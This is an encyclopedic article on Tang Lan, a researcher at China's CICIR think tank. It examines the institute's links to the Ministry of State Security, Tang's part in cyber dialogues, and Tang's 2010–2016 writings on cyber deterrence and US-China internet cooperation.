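# Tang Lan: career and writings at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations

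## Tang Lan's posts at CICIR and part in international dialogues

Tang Lan is a Chinese researcher on cybersecurity and technology policy. In 2015 and 2016 Tang was a deputy director of one of the institutes within the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Tang has written at least two pieces for readers abroad, a 2010 essay with Zhang Xin for the EastWest Institute and an October 2015 commentary on China, the United States and the internet.

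Very little about Tang personally is public. Anyone trying to judge whose views Tang's writing carries has to start from the employer.

### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

CICIR studies foreign countries for the Chinese government. It also publishes journals, trains graduate students and receives foreign visitors. Many of the details come from *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) by the Open Source Center, a US intelligence unit that monitored foreign media. The profile summarises CICIR's website, which lists among the institute's functions submitting research to "relevant government departments", taking on government-commissioned projects and running joint research with institutions abroad. In 2011 CICIR had 380 researchers and administrators, 150 of them research fellows or associate research fellows.

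Seven of CICIR's eleven institutes covered a country or region, such as Russia, Japan or Latin America. The other four each covered a subject, including Tang's, which the profile calls the Institute of Information and Social Development Studies (信息与社会发展研究所). CICIR as a whole focused mainly on the United States. Its main Chinese-language journal devoted 53 percent of its foreign affairs articles to America from June 2009 to December 2010, and its English-language journal devoted 60 percent.

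Chinese media rarely mention CICIR's link to the Ministry of State Security. The Open Source Center found one exception, a 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. More recently, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has described CICIR as a top think tank under the ministry, with significant influence on how Chinese leaders think about foreign policy.

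CICIR's affiliation with the ministry looks secure, but its exact place in the organisation is less certain. *Cheng Ming*, a Hong Kong monthly hostile to Beijing and, according to the Open Source Center, prone to sensationalise, claimed in the 1990s that CICIR was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". A rival monthly, *Chien Shao*, agreed that CICIR did intelligence analysis for the ministry but disputed the label. It said CICIR had been the eighth bureau of an older Communist Party intelligence department, and that its status changed when that department merged into the new ministry in 1983. David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, wrote in 2002 that the ministry paid most of CICIR's bills, but that CICIR's main customer was the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the party's top foreign policy body. Shambaugh called CICIR a "Soviet-style intelligence organ".

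A CICIR researcher's work is more likely to reach officials, since CICIR passes research to the government, but working there does not make someone an intelligence officer. Shambaugh wrote that CICIR's leaders "all share lengthy and shadowy careers in the intelligence service", but that remark was about the leadership. The Open Source Center could find only one senior ministry official who had worked at CICIR, Geng Huichang, who was CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993 and became minister in 2007. The Center's profile includes biographies of twelve CICIR leaders and prominent scholars, but not Tang, and contains no evidence either way about Tang's own relationship with the ministry.

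In *Views from the People's Republic of China on US-China Relations*, a memo for the American research organisation CNA, Kerrigan (2021) reviewed 67 articles that Chinese specialists published between January and July 2021, several of them by CICIR staff. Kerrigan warns against treating such articles as official policy. They do indicate what specialists may discuss in public, and some of the writers have access to decision-makers through their institutions.

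The CICIR articles in that sample make recognisably individual arguments. Yuan Peng, then CICIR's president, and Sun Chenghao, an assistant research fellow, saw a narrow "window" for easing tension with the new Biden administration. Li Yan, a deputy director of CICIR's American institute, attacked that administration's formula of competing, cooperating and confronting as "logically flawed". But none of them strayed far from positions Beijing could accept. Tang's signed texts are therefore decent evidence of what Tang chose to argue in public, but rather weak evidence of private belief where they match the government line, because open disagreement would have been much harder to publish.

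### Education and posts

A byline of 2 October 2015 on the commentary website China-US Focus lists Tang as "Deputy Director, Institute of Information and Social Development, CICIR". *Ensuring Strategic Stability and Prosperity in Cyberspace* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 27 June 2016), an account of a panel in Beijing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the same rank at the "Institute of Information and Societal Development". The two names are almost certainly different translations of the same institute's name, since CICIR's 2011 list of institutes has only one that fits.

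No full biography of Tang has been found. Tang's education, the date Tang joined CICIR and any post after June 2016 are unknown. The Chinese form of the name is probably 唐岚, but this is unconfirmed.

CICIR later had an Institute of Science and Cyber Security, whose name suggests that it covered Tang Lan's subject. Asia Growth Partners' *Tang Xinhua*, an online CV of a different researcher, lists a post there from August 2020 to December 2022. Tang Xinhua came to that post from CICIR's Institute of World Politics, and the CV does not mention Tang Lan's information institute. It therefore gives no evidence that CICIR renamed the information institute or that Tang Lan moved to the Institute of Science and Cyber Security.

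Readers may confuse Tang Lan with Tang Xinhua, who shares the surname and has written about AI. Tang Xinhua's CV includes a 2018 paper on using AI in international risk assessment and a 2020 paper on "intelligent decision-making" in government. A reader looking for work on AI by a CICIR researcher called Tang will probably find those papers first. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who works on AI governance, is also a different person.

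### Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues

Much of the contact between Chinese and foreign cyber specialists takes place in unofficial talks. In a Track II dialogue, non-officials such as scholars and retired officials from different countries discuss matters their governments dispute. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, usually in a private capacity. Participants in both can test an idea or explain an objection without committing a government to anything, and can then report back to officials at home.

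CICIR is well placed to take part in international dialogues. According to the Open Source Center, its website describes a programme of international conferences, closed-door meetings with foreign guests and trips to academic meetings overseas. CICIR's tie to the Ministry of State Security gives foreign delegations reason to think that what people say in meetings will reach the Chinese government, and equally strong reason to speak carefully.

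In 2012, CICIR and CSIS discussed the Budapest Convention as part of their long-running cyber dialogue. The Council of Europe developed this cybercrime treaty, which China has declined to join. It gives members a framework for cooperating on investigations and a guide for writing their own cybercrime laws. In *'Cybersecurity' Threat or Opportunity*, a set of slides for a China-India think tank forum in Beijing, Datta (2017) reports CICIR as saying that a United Nations treaty could serve developing countries better in fighting cybercrime and that the convention's rules on collecting evidence across borders could violate state sovereignty. The concern is that an investigator who gathers data held in another country is exercising state power on foreign territory.

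These complaints are separate. The first is about whose needs a treaty serves, and moving the negotiation to the United Nations might resolve it. The second is about what the rules allow, and it would remain if a United Nations treaty gave equally strong powers to collect evidence. Datta, then policy director of the Centre for Internet & Society in India, treats China's refusal to join as part of a state-centred approach to international agreements on cyberspace. But in the same slides Datta attributes very similar objections to India, which had also stayed out and wanted a new convention negotiated by more countries, so CICIR's argument was not peculiar to China. It was also the institution's argument, since Datta does not mention Tang and nothing connects Tang to that round.

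The dialogue was still going five years later. *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), a blog post from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the tenth round took place in Beijing in the second week of January 2017, with government officials, think tank analysts and academics taking part. That makes it a Track 1.5 meeting by the definitions above, although Datta calls the 2012 round Track II. People in the field use the two labels loosely, so the participants are a better guide to the type of meeting.

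### Tang's recorded appearance

The Carnegie panel of 27 June 2016 is the only meeting whose published record names Tang. The Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, the Carnegie Endowment's centre in Beijing, hosted it. Tong Zhao, an associate in Carnegie's nuclear policy programme, moderated, and the other listed speakers were Li Bin and Tim Maurer, both of Carnegie. Tang was the only one of the four from a Chinese government-affiliated institution. The panel was a discussion among researchers, less formal than a standing dialogue between delegations.

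Zhao and colleagues attribute the remarks in the discussion to "panelists", "speakers" or "experts", not to any individual. The panel held that cyber operations had created a form of aggression between economic sanctions and conventional war, and that attacks by states could escalate because the norms were unclear. Speakers wanted countries to agree on norms first and then build international law on them. According to the summary, China and the United States had accepted common norms at the United Nations but still disagreed about how to govern use of the internet.

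Much of the rest of the discussion concerned how existing law applies to cyberspace. A United Nations group of government experts had affirmed in 2013 that international law covers cyberspace, but the panelists complained that its report was unclear about how. They also discussed attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack. They agreed that identifying the source of a theft is critical, and that state-sponsored groups can be hard to tell from independent ones. A second United Nations report, in 2015, had aimed to set a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The panelists saw little consensus on how countries should work together to stop independent attackers.

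The summary is good evidence that Tang took part and of what the panel covered, but it does not show which points Tang made. Assigning the points that sound Chinese to Tang would be guesswork, because Li Bin and Tong Zhao were also in the discussion, and doubts about attribution or the reach of existing law were common on both sides.

Tang's post would also have made Tang a plausible delegate to CICIR's European talks. The Sino-European Cyber Dialogue brings CICIR together with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. Its sixth meeting took place in Hangzhou on 14 and 15 November 2016, less than five months after the Carnegie panel. HCSS counted 36 participants and nine European countries represented. The agenda overlapped heavily with the panel's, covering how international law applies, how to put norms into practice, and which confidence-building measures might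 lower the risk of conflict. Both delegations agreed that significant interference in another state's internal affairs is unacceptable. The account does not name the participants, so it does not show whether Tang attended.

The same is true of later rounds. HCSS reported 42 participants at the eighth meeting, held in Beijing in September 2019, and called the format Track 1.5. CICIR afterwards gave the European delegation a research paper on sovereignty in cyberspace, but HCSS did not name its author in the report. The ninth meeting, held in Berlin and online in October 2021, drew more than 50 academics and officials. HCSS now called the series Track II, and the briefings touched on how each side handled AI. CICIR was still organising talks with Europeans in 2025, by then with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In *Opening Remarks by Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs*, a Chinese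 foreign ministry speech at the China-Europe Cyber Dialogue, Wang (2025) thanks both institutions but names no researcher from either.

Accounts of recent meetings on AI mention CICIR but not Tang. On 14 January 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) hosted a forum on AI and international security for nearly 30 experts. The sessions covered military uses of AI, its spread to terrorists and criminals, and China's proposals for international rules. CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University that took part, lists CICIR among the institutions represented, but the only people it names are session chairs and moderators from Tsinghua. CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington, rather than CICIR, run the main unofficial (Track II) dialogue between China and the United States on the subject. According to CISS, they have held it since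 October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by 2026.

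## Tang Lan's publications on cybersecurity and AI

Tang published a second commentary for China-US Focus on 4 January 2016, following the 2010 essay with Zhang Xin and the October 2015 commentary. It is the only one of the three texts available in full. A brief search, which did not cover CICIR's journal or recent Chinese news, found no text by Tang on AI.

### "Can Cyber Deterrence Work?"

Tang and Zhang's essay opened the EastWest Institute's *Global Cyber Deterrence*, a discussion paper dated 15 April 2010. The institute, a New York think tank that ran unofficial talks between rival powers, had asked "top cyber experts" in five countries how to build an effective system of cyber deterrence. Cyber deterrence means dissuading people from attacking computer networks, either by threatening retaliation or by making attacks unlikely to succeed.

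Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2010) wrote from China, the United States, Russia, India and Norway. Harry Raduege, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, contributed an essay on why America needs a "cyber triad". Dmitry Grigoriev wrote about Russian priorities, Pavan Duggal about legal issues, and the Norwegian judge Stein Schjølberg about the case for a United Nations treaty on cyberspace.

The institute wanted the essays to start discussion at its first Worldwide Cybersecurity Summit, held in Dallas on 3–5 May 2010. It expected hundreds of business leaders, technical experts and security officials to attend. For about three years, it had been pressing senior Chinese and Russian leaders to cooperate on cybersecurity. It presented the volume as a first step towards trust and endorsed none of the proposals. The invitation is decent evidence that Tang already had some standing abroad as a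 cybersecurity specialist, five years before the earliest byline that lists a position.

The full text of Tang and Zhang's essay was unavailable, so their answer to their own question is unknown here. Raduege's text was also unavailable, so the two essays could be compared only by their titles.

The debate they were joining is much better documented. In that autumn's issue of the American journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Goodman (2010) counted at least 20 authors who had contributed to the study of cyber deterrence since a 1996 article. They agreed that cyberspace posed new problems for deterrence, but not on whether anyone could overcome them. There were hardly any case studies to settle the matter, so Goodman thought scholars had only educated opinions.

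Cyber deterrence is difficult in large part because a threat to retaliate works only if attackers expect their victims to identify them. Adam Segal explained in *A Chinese View on Why Cyber Deterrence Is So Hard* that attackers can route an attack through another country's networks, and that tracing it to a computer in one country does not prove that the government there was behind it. Also, much hostile activity is espionage, and few would believe a threat of military action over stolen data.

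In *美国网络威慑理论之争*, a Chinese review of the American debate, He Qisong (2013) likewise put attribution first and added a problem with signalling. A government can parade a missile without weakening it, but displaying a cyber weapon gives its opponent a chance to work out a defence. Retaliation could also do serious damage. American theorists therefore mostly preferred deterrence by denial, which means making attacks fail, although they accepted that good defences would not deter every attacker.

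Chinese writers used similar arguments to question American strategy. Segal describes an article in *China Defense Daily* that credited the United States with enormous advantages, including 10 of the world's 13 root servers, the machines at the top of the internet's address system. Its author still thought the US military would struggle to deter attackers, because Washington would find it hard to prove to others who was responsible for an attack, its ability to detect attacks in advance was doubtful, and a network hit in retaliation might recover quickly.

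Segal also suggested that the article might itself be an attempt to weaken American deterrence. American officials had been telling reporters that they could identify particular Chinese hacking groups, which might strengthen deterrence by making hackers less confident of staying hidden. A Chinese article insisting that deterrence cannot work might undo some of that effect. Readers could suspect a strategic motive in any Chinese essay on deterrence for an American audience, including Tang and Zhang's, whatever it concludes, but that suspicion does not weaken the arguments about attribution.

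Translation can also mislead readers of the essay. The Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence", *weishe* (威慑), has a wider meaning. Segal writes in *An Expansive, and Dangerous, Chinese View on Cyber Deterrence* that it covers both threats that stop an opponent from acting and threats that force an opponent to act or submit. American strategists call the second kind compellence. A Chinese author and an American author could therefore both endorse "cyber deterrence" in English and mean different policies.

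Chinese opinion on cyber deterrence has varied and changed, so Segal's finding that most openly published Chinese writing discounted it is not enough to place Tang and Zhang among the doubters. Zhang and Creemers, in *The Evolution of Chinese Perspectives on Cyber Deterrence and Attribution*, write that China early on built offensive capabilities to create a kind of mutually assured destruction in cyberspace. As it came to depend more on its own networks, it turned to defence and resilience, and more recently to attribution. In *网络空间的攻防平衡与网络威慑的构建*, Shen Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2018) argued that the attribution problem was soluble and that cyber deterrence had become feasible. They thought the sceptics had failed to separate minor incidents from major attacks.

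The literature was also small. EU Cyber Direct counted only three Chinese academic articles on cyber deterrence, all inspired by a 2015 white paper on military strategy. That count looks too low, or at least narrow, since He Qisong's article appeared two years before the white paper. Tang and Zhang's essay is earlier still, so it would be useful evidence of Chinese thinking before cyber deterrence became a regular part of military doctrine.

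It would be poor evidence of current Chinese thinking. According to Zhang and Creemers, China used to maintain that technical attribution was nearly impossible and that publicly accusing other states was counterproductive and hypocritical. China's computer virus response centre has since made a public attribution of its own, which Zhang and Creemers take as a sign that the official position has changed. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, a joint study by American and Chinese researchers, found that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution were increasingly harming relations. By November 2025, Weber (2025), in *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up*, was urging Western governments to respond with more joint attributions.

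### The October 2015 commentary

Tang's next known text appeared a week after Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington. According to the summary on China-US Focus, Xi had pledged that China would not exclude Western technologies and best practices as it developed its internet economy and strengthened its online defences. Tang took the pledge as showing that China was sincere about dialogue and cooperation.

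The website belongs to the China-United States Exchange Foundation, whose chairman in 2015 was Tung Chee Hwa, Hong Kong's first chief executive. The site also published critics of Beijing. A commentary of 30 September, two days before Tang's, warned that the cyber agreement Xi had just reached with Barack Obama might have created more "diplomatic minefields" than it removed.

Two disputes lay behind Xi's pledge, one over espionage and one over market access. The espionage dispute had worsened in May 2014, when the US Justice Department indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) on charges of stealing intellectual property from American companies. According to China Daily (2015), China denied the charges and suspended a new channel for talks on the subject. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how to manage relations without a formal cyber dialogue and whether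 the two sides could return to one.

Governments routinely steal one another's secrets, but American officials considered it illegitimate for a state to steal from companies to benefit its own firms. In May 2015 Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute asked on China-US Focus whether passing stolen commercial secrets to civilian firms was Chinese government policy. A month later, a hack of the US government's personnel office, which many blamed on China, revived the argument about what counts as ordinary espionage.

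By September the Obama administration was proposing sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from cyber espionage. As Martina (2015), in *China will work with U.S. on hacking, defend its interests*, reported, Obama told executives on 16 September that the United States would consider industrial espionage in cyberspace an "act of aggression". A senior Chinese official replied the next day that China opposed internet attacks and wanted to cooperate, but would defend its interests. (China-US Focus has an unsigned entry of 16 September about Obama's frustration over deterring such attacks. Tang's name is not on it.)

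Xi arrived in Seattle the following week. He said in a speech there that the Chinese government would not condone hacking or commercial theft, would punish violations, and was ready to set up a high-level dialogue on cybercrime (Fortune, 2015). Daniel Kritenbrink, Obama's senior adviser on China, responded, "We won't paper over those differences." The two governments still reached an agreement during the visit. Lu (2015), in *Cyber Strategies of Great Powers*, lists its main elements as information sharing, cooperation against cybercrime, some basic norms for states, a group of senior experts, a high-level dialogue and a hotline.

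Market access was a separate complaint. A draft Chinese anti-terrorism law would have required foreign companies to install "backdoors" giving the authorities hidden access to their computers and networks. China put the draft under review after Western objections. Chinese commentators replied that Beijing had good reason to worry about security because foreign suppliers dominated the computer systems of China's government, banks and research institutes. Li Zheng, a CICIR researcher, argued in May 2015 that new security rules might even bring American and Chinese technology firms more opportunities to work together. Tang's October commentary was similarly reassuring.

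Tang's reading relies on a pledge about technology, which is weak evidence of sincerity about espionage. A country that wants foreign technology has an obvious reason to let it in, and that desire could also lead it to steal what it cannot buy. A pledge is also easy to make before anyone has to keep it. In Tang's favour, Xi had also made a promise about commercial theft, and the planned dialogue gave Washington somewhere to complain if China broke it.

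Other observers of the summit disagreed about how much had changed. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, a China-US Focus digest published in October 2015, Cheng Li of the Brookings Institution noted that the agreement used the term "cybercrime" rather than "cyber theft", which the Chinese found offensive. Li thought this constructive and expected better protection of commercial secrets. But the change in wording also let both sides avoid saying who had been stealing from whom. In the same digest, David Shambaugh judged the summit a success but warned that mistrust had returned within a few months of earlier summits.

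The first friction came sooner. The Wilson Center's *The Month in U.S.-China Relations 中美关系月报 (October 2015)* (2015) cites a *Financial Times* report of 7 October that US authorities had named three Chinese state-owned companies as beneficiaries of trade secrets stolen by Chinese military hackers. The accusation was embarrassing for Beijing, but it came less than two weeks after the agreement and almost certainly concerned older thefts, so it is not evidence that Xi had already broken the promise.

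*What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, an EastWest Institute commentary that also ran on China-US Focus, offers a fairer test. It says that neither country had had much success in getting the other to help when an attack seemed to come from its territory, and that better cooperation on such incidents would be real progress. At the first round of the new dialogue, in early December, officials agreed on guiding principles, a hotline, joint work on cases and training for law-enforcement officers. That is respectable progress for ten weeks and gives Tang's optimism about dialogue some support, although agreeing to investigate cases together is easier than doing it. The senior experts' group, which was supposed to discuss norms, had apparently still not met when Segal called for it to do so in early 2016.

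Xi's pledge on technology looks weaker when viewed over a longer period. The French research institute Ifri (2022) traces how China's approach to cyberspace shifted from relying on foreign technology to a concern with security and self-reliance. Self-reliance means replacing Western products when China can, though not necessarily banning them. That is much less welcoming than the message Tang drew from the visit.

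### The January 2016 commentary

Tang wrote *Wuzhen Proposals will Boost Sino-US Cyber Cooperation* (2016) about the second World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government held in Wuzhen on 16–18 December 2015. Xi gave the keynote speech, setting out four principles and five proposals for governing the internet. Tang wanted to persuade readers abroad that these proposals offered the United States a basis for cooperation.

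Tang begins by summarising Xi's programme in three phrases. "Shared by all" means spreading the benefits of the internet to poorer countries, because without help the benefits tend to go to those who already have them. "Governed by all" means that governments and everyone else with a stake should contribute to the rules, because no single solution fits every threat. Together they are supposed to create a "community of shared future in cyberspace", in which countries consider others when pursuing their own security.

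Tang then argues that China and the United States are the right countries to start. They compete but need each other, and any agreement between them would help bring about a global framework. They also agree on more than people think. China, Tang writes, accepts that information has to flow and does not object to companies, technical experts and civil society taking part in internet governance. Tang adds that both countries, as big powers, should show restraint and build on the 2015 agreements with more concrete steps.

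Tang's claim that agreement between the two powers would spread was already coming true. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, China reached a similar agreement with Britain soon after the one with Washington and expected to sign another with Germany in 2016. In November 2015 the G20 countries accepted the norm against conducting or supporting cyber theft of intellectual property. Tang mentions none of this, although it is better evidence for the argument than anything in the commentary. It shows that the norm was popular, but not that governments obeyed it.

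The claim about internet governance is harder to accept. Tang complains that American reporters took words such as "sovereignty" out of context and attributed the word "control" to Xi. But Lu Wei, then China's top internet official, had presented "cyber sovereignty" as official policy, as Franz-Stefan Gady noted in an earlier commentary on China-US Focus. Tang's three phrases omit it. The real disagreement was over how much say governments should have compared with everyone else, which a list of permitted participants does not settle.

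Tang's remarks on the flow of information similarly do not match the Great Firewall, which restricts access to Facebook, Twitter and Google from inside China. The closest Tang comes to addressing this is to say that no view of the internet is more "correct" than another and that countries should learn from each other. That might justify tolerating China's system, but it does not show that China shares the American view of open information.

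Attendance at Wuzhen is also evidence against the view that the programme was for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Internet Conference* described a risk for Beijing that the event would influence only China's friends. Most of the heads of government who spoke at the opening came from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a grouping of China, Russia and Central Asian states, while the United States and other Western governments sent embassy staff. Tang pointed instead to Apple Pay's announced partnership with China UnionPay and Microsoft's plan to work with Chinese researchers on Windows 10. Both deals support the view that China had not shut out Western technology. But in each, the American company was working with a Chinese partner, so the deals are little evidence of how freely a foreign company could operate alone.

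The most serious objection to Tang's call for restraint draws on Thomas (2012), who had argued in *Three Faces of the Cyber Dragon* that China talked of peace in cyberspace while conducting large-scale espionage and planning for pre-emptive attacks. Tang's commentary never mentions espionage, although espionage was the main reason for the tension with Washington. Nothing in the commentary would change the mind of a reader who accepted Thomas's account.

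Two days after Tang's commentary appeared, the *People's Daily* published an article on cyber deterrence by Yuan Yi of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-PLA*. Yuan recommended scouting foreign networks in advance and planting backdoors and logic bombs, hidden code that does damage when triggered. Yuan also wanted commanders to issue warnings and escalate in controlled steps. Segal thought the article almost certainly did not represent the views of the PLA as a whole, but doubted that it was far outside the mainstream. The article gave American readers reason to wonder whether the people who would have to exercise the restraint Tang urged agreed with her.

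Tang's position is easier to defend on grounds of self-interest than goodwill. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found that PLA strategists tended to see writing cyber rules as a competition among great powers. It also found that awareness of China's own vulnerability and of superior American offensive capabilities could give the PLA a reason to accept limits. An agreement on that basis would not require mutual trust, but it might last only as long as China saw itself as the weaker side.

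Ten years later, Tang's hope that the two countries would set an example looks badly out of date. Weber describes PLA cyber operations as bolder than before and cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese government hacking group. Xiao and Cao (2025), in *Toward a fair and secure global cyberspace*, repeat a Chinese accusation that the US National Security Agency has attacked China's National Time Service Center since 2022, partly to plant code that could paralyse it. Both cases concern the wider restraint Tang was asking for, not the theft of commercial secrets, so they don't show that the 2015 promise on theft failed.

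Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, with which CICIR is affiliated, has also taken a much harsher tone. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Chen accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber technology industry and forming alliances to block its international cooperation. He called this the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity. It is not known whether Tang would now agree.
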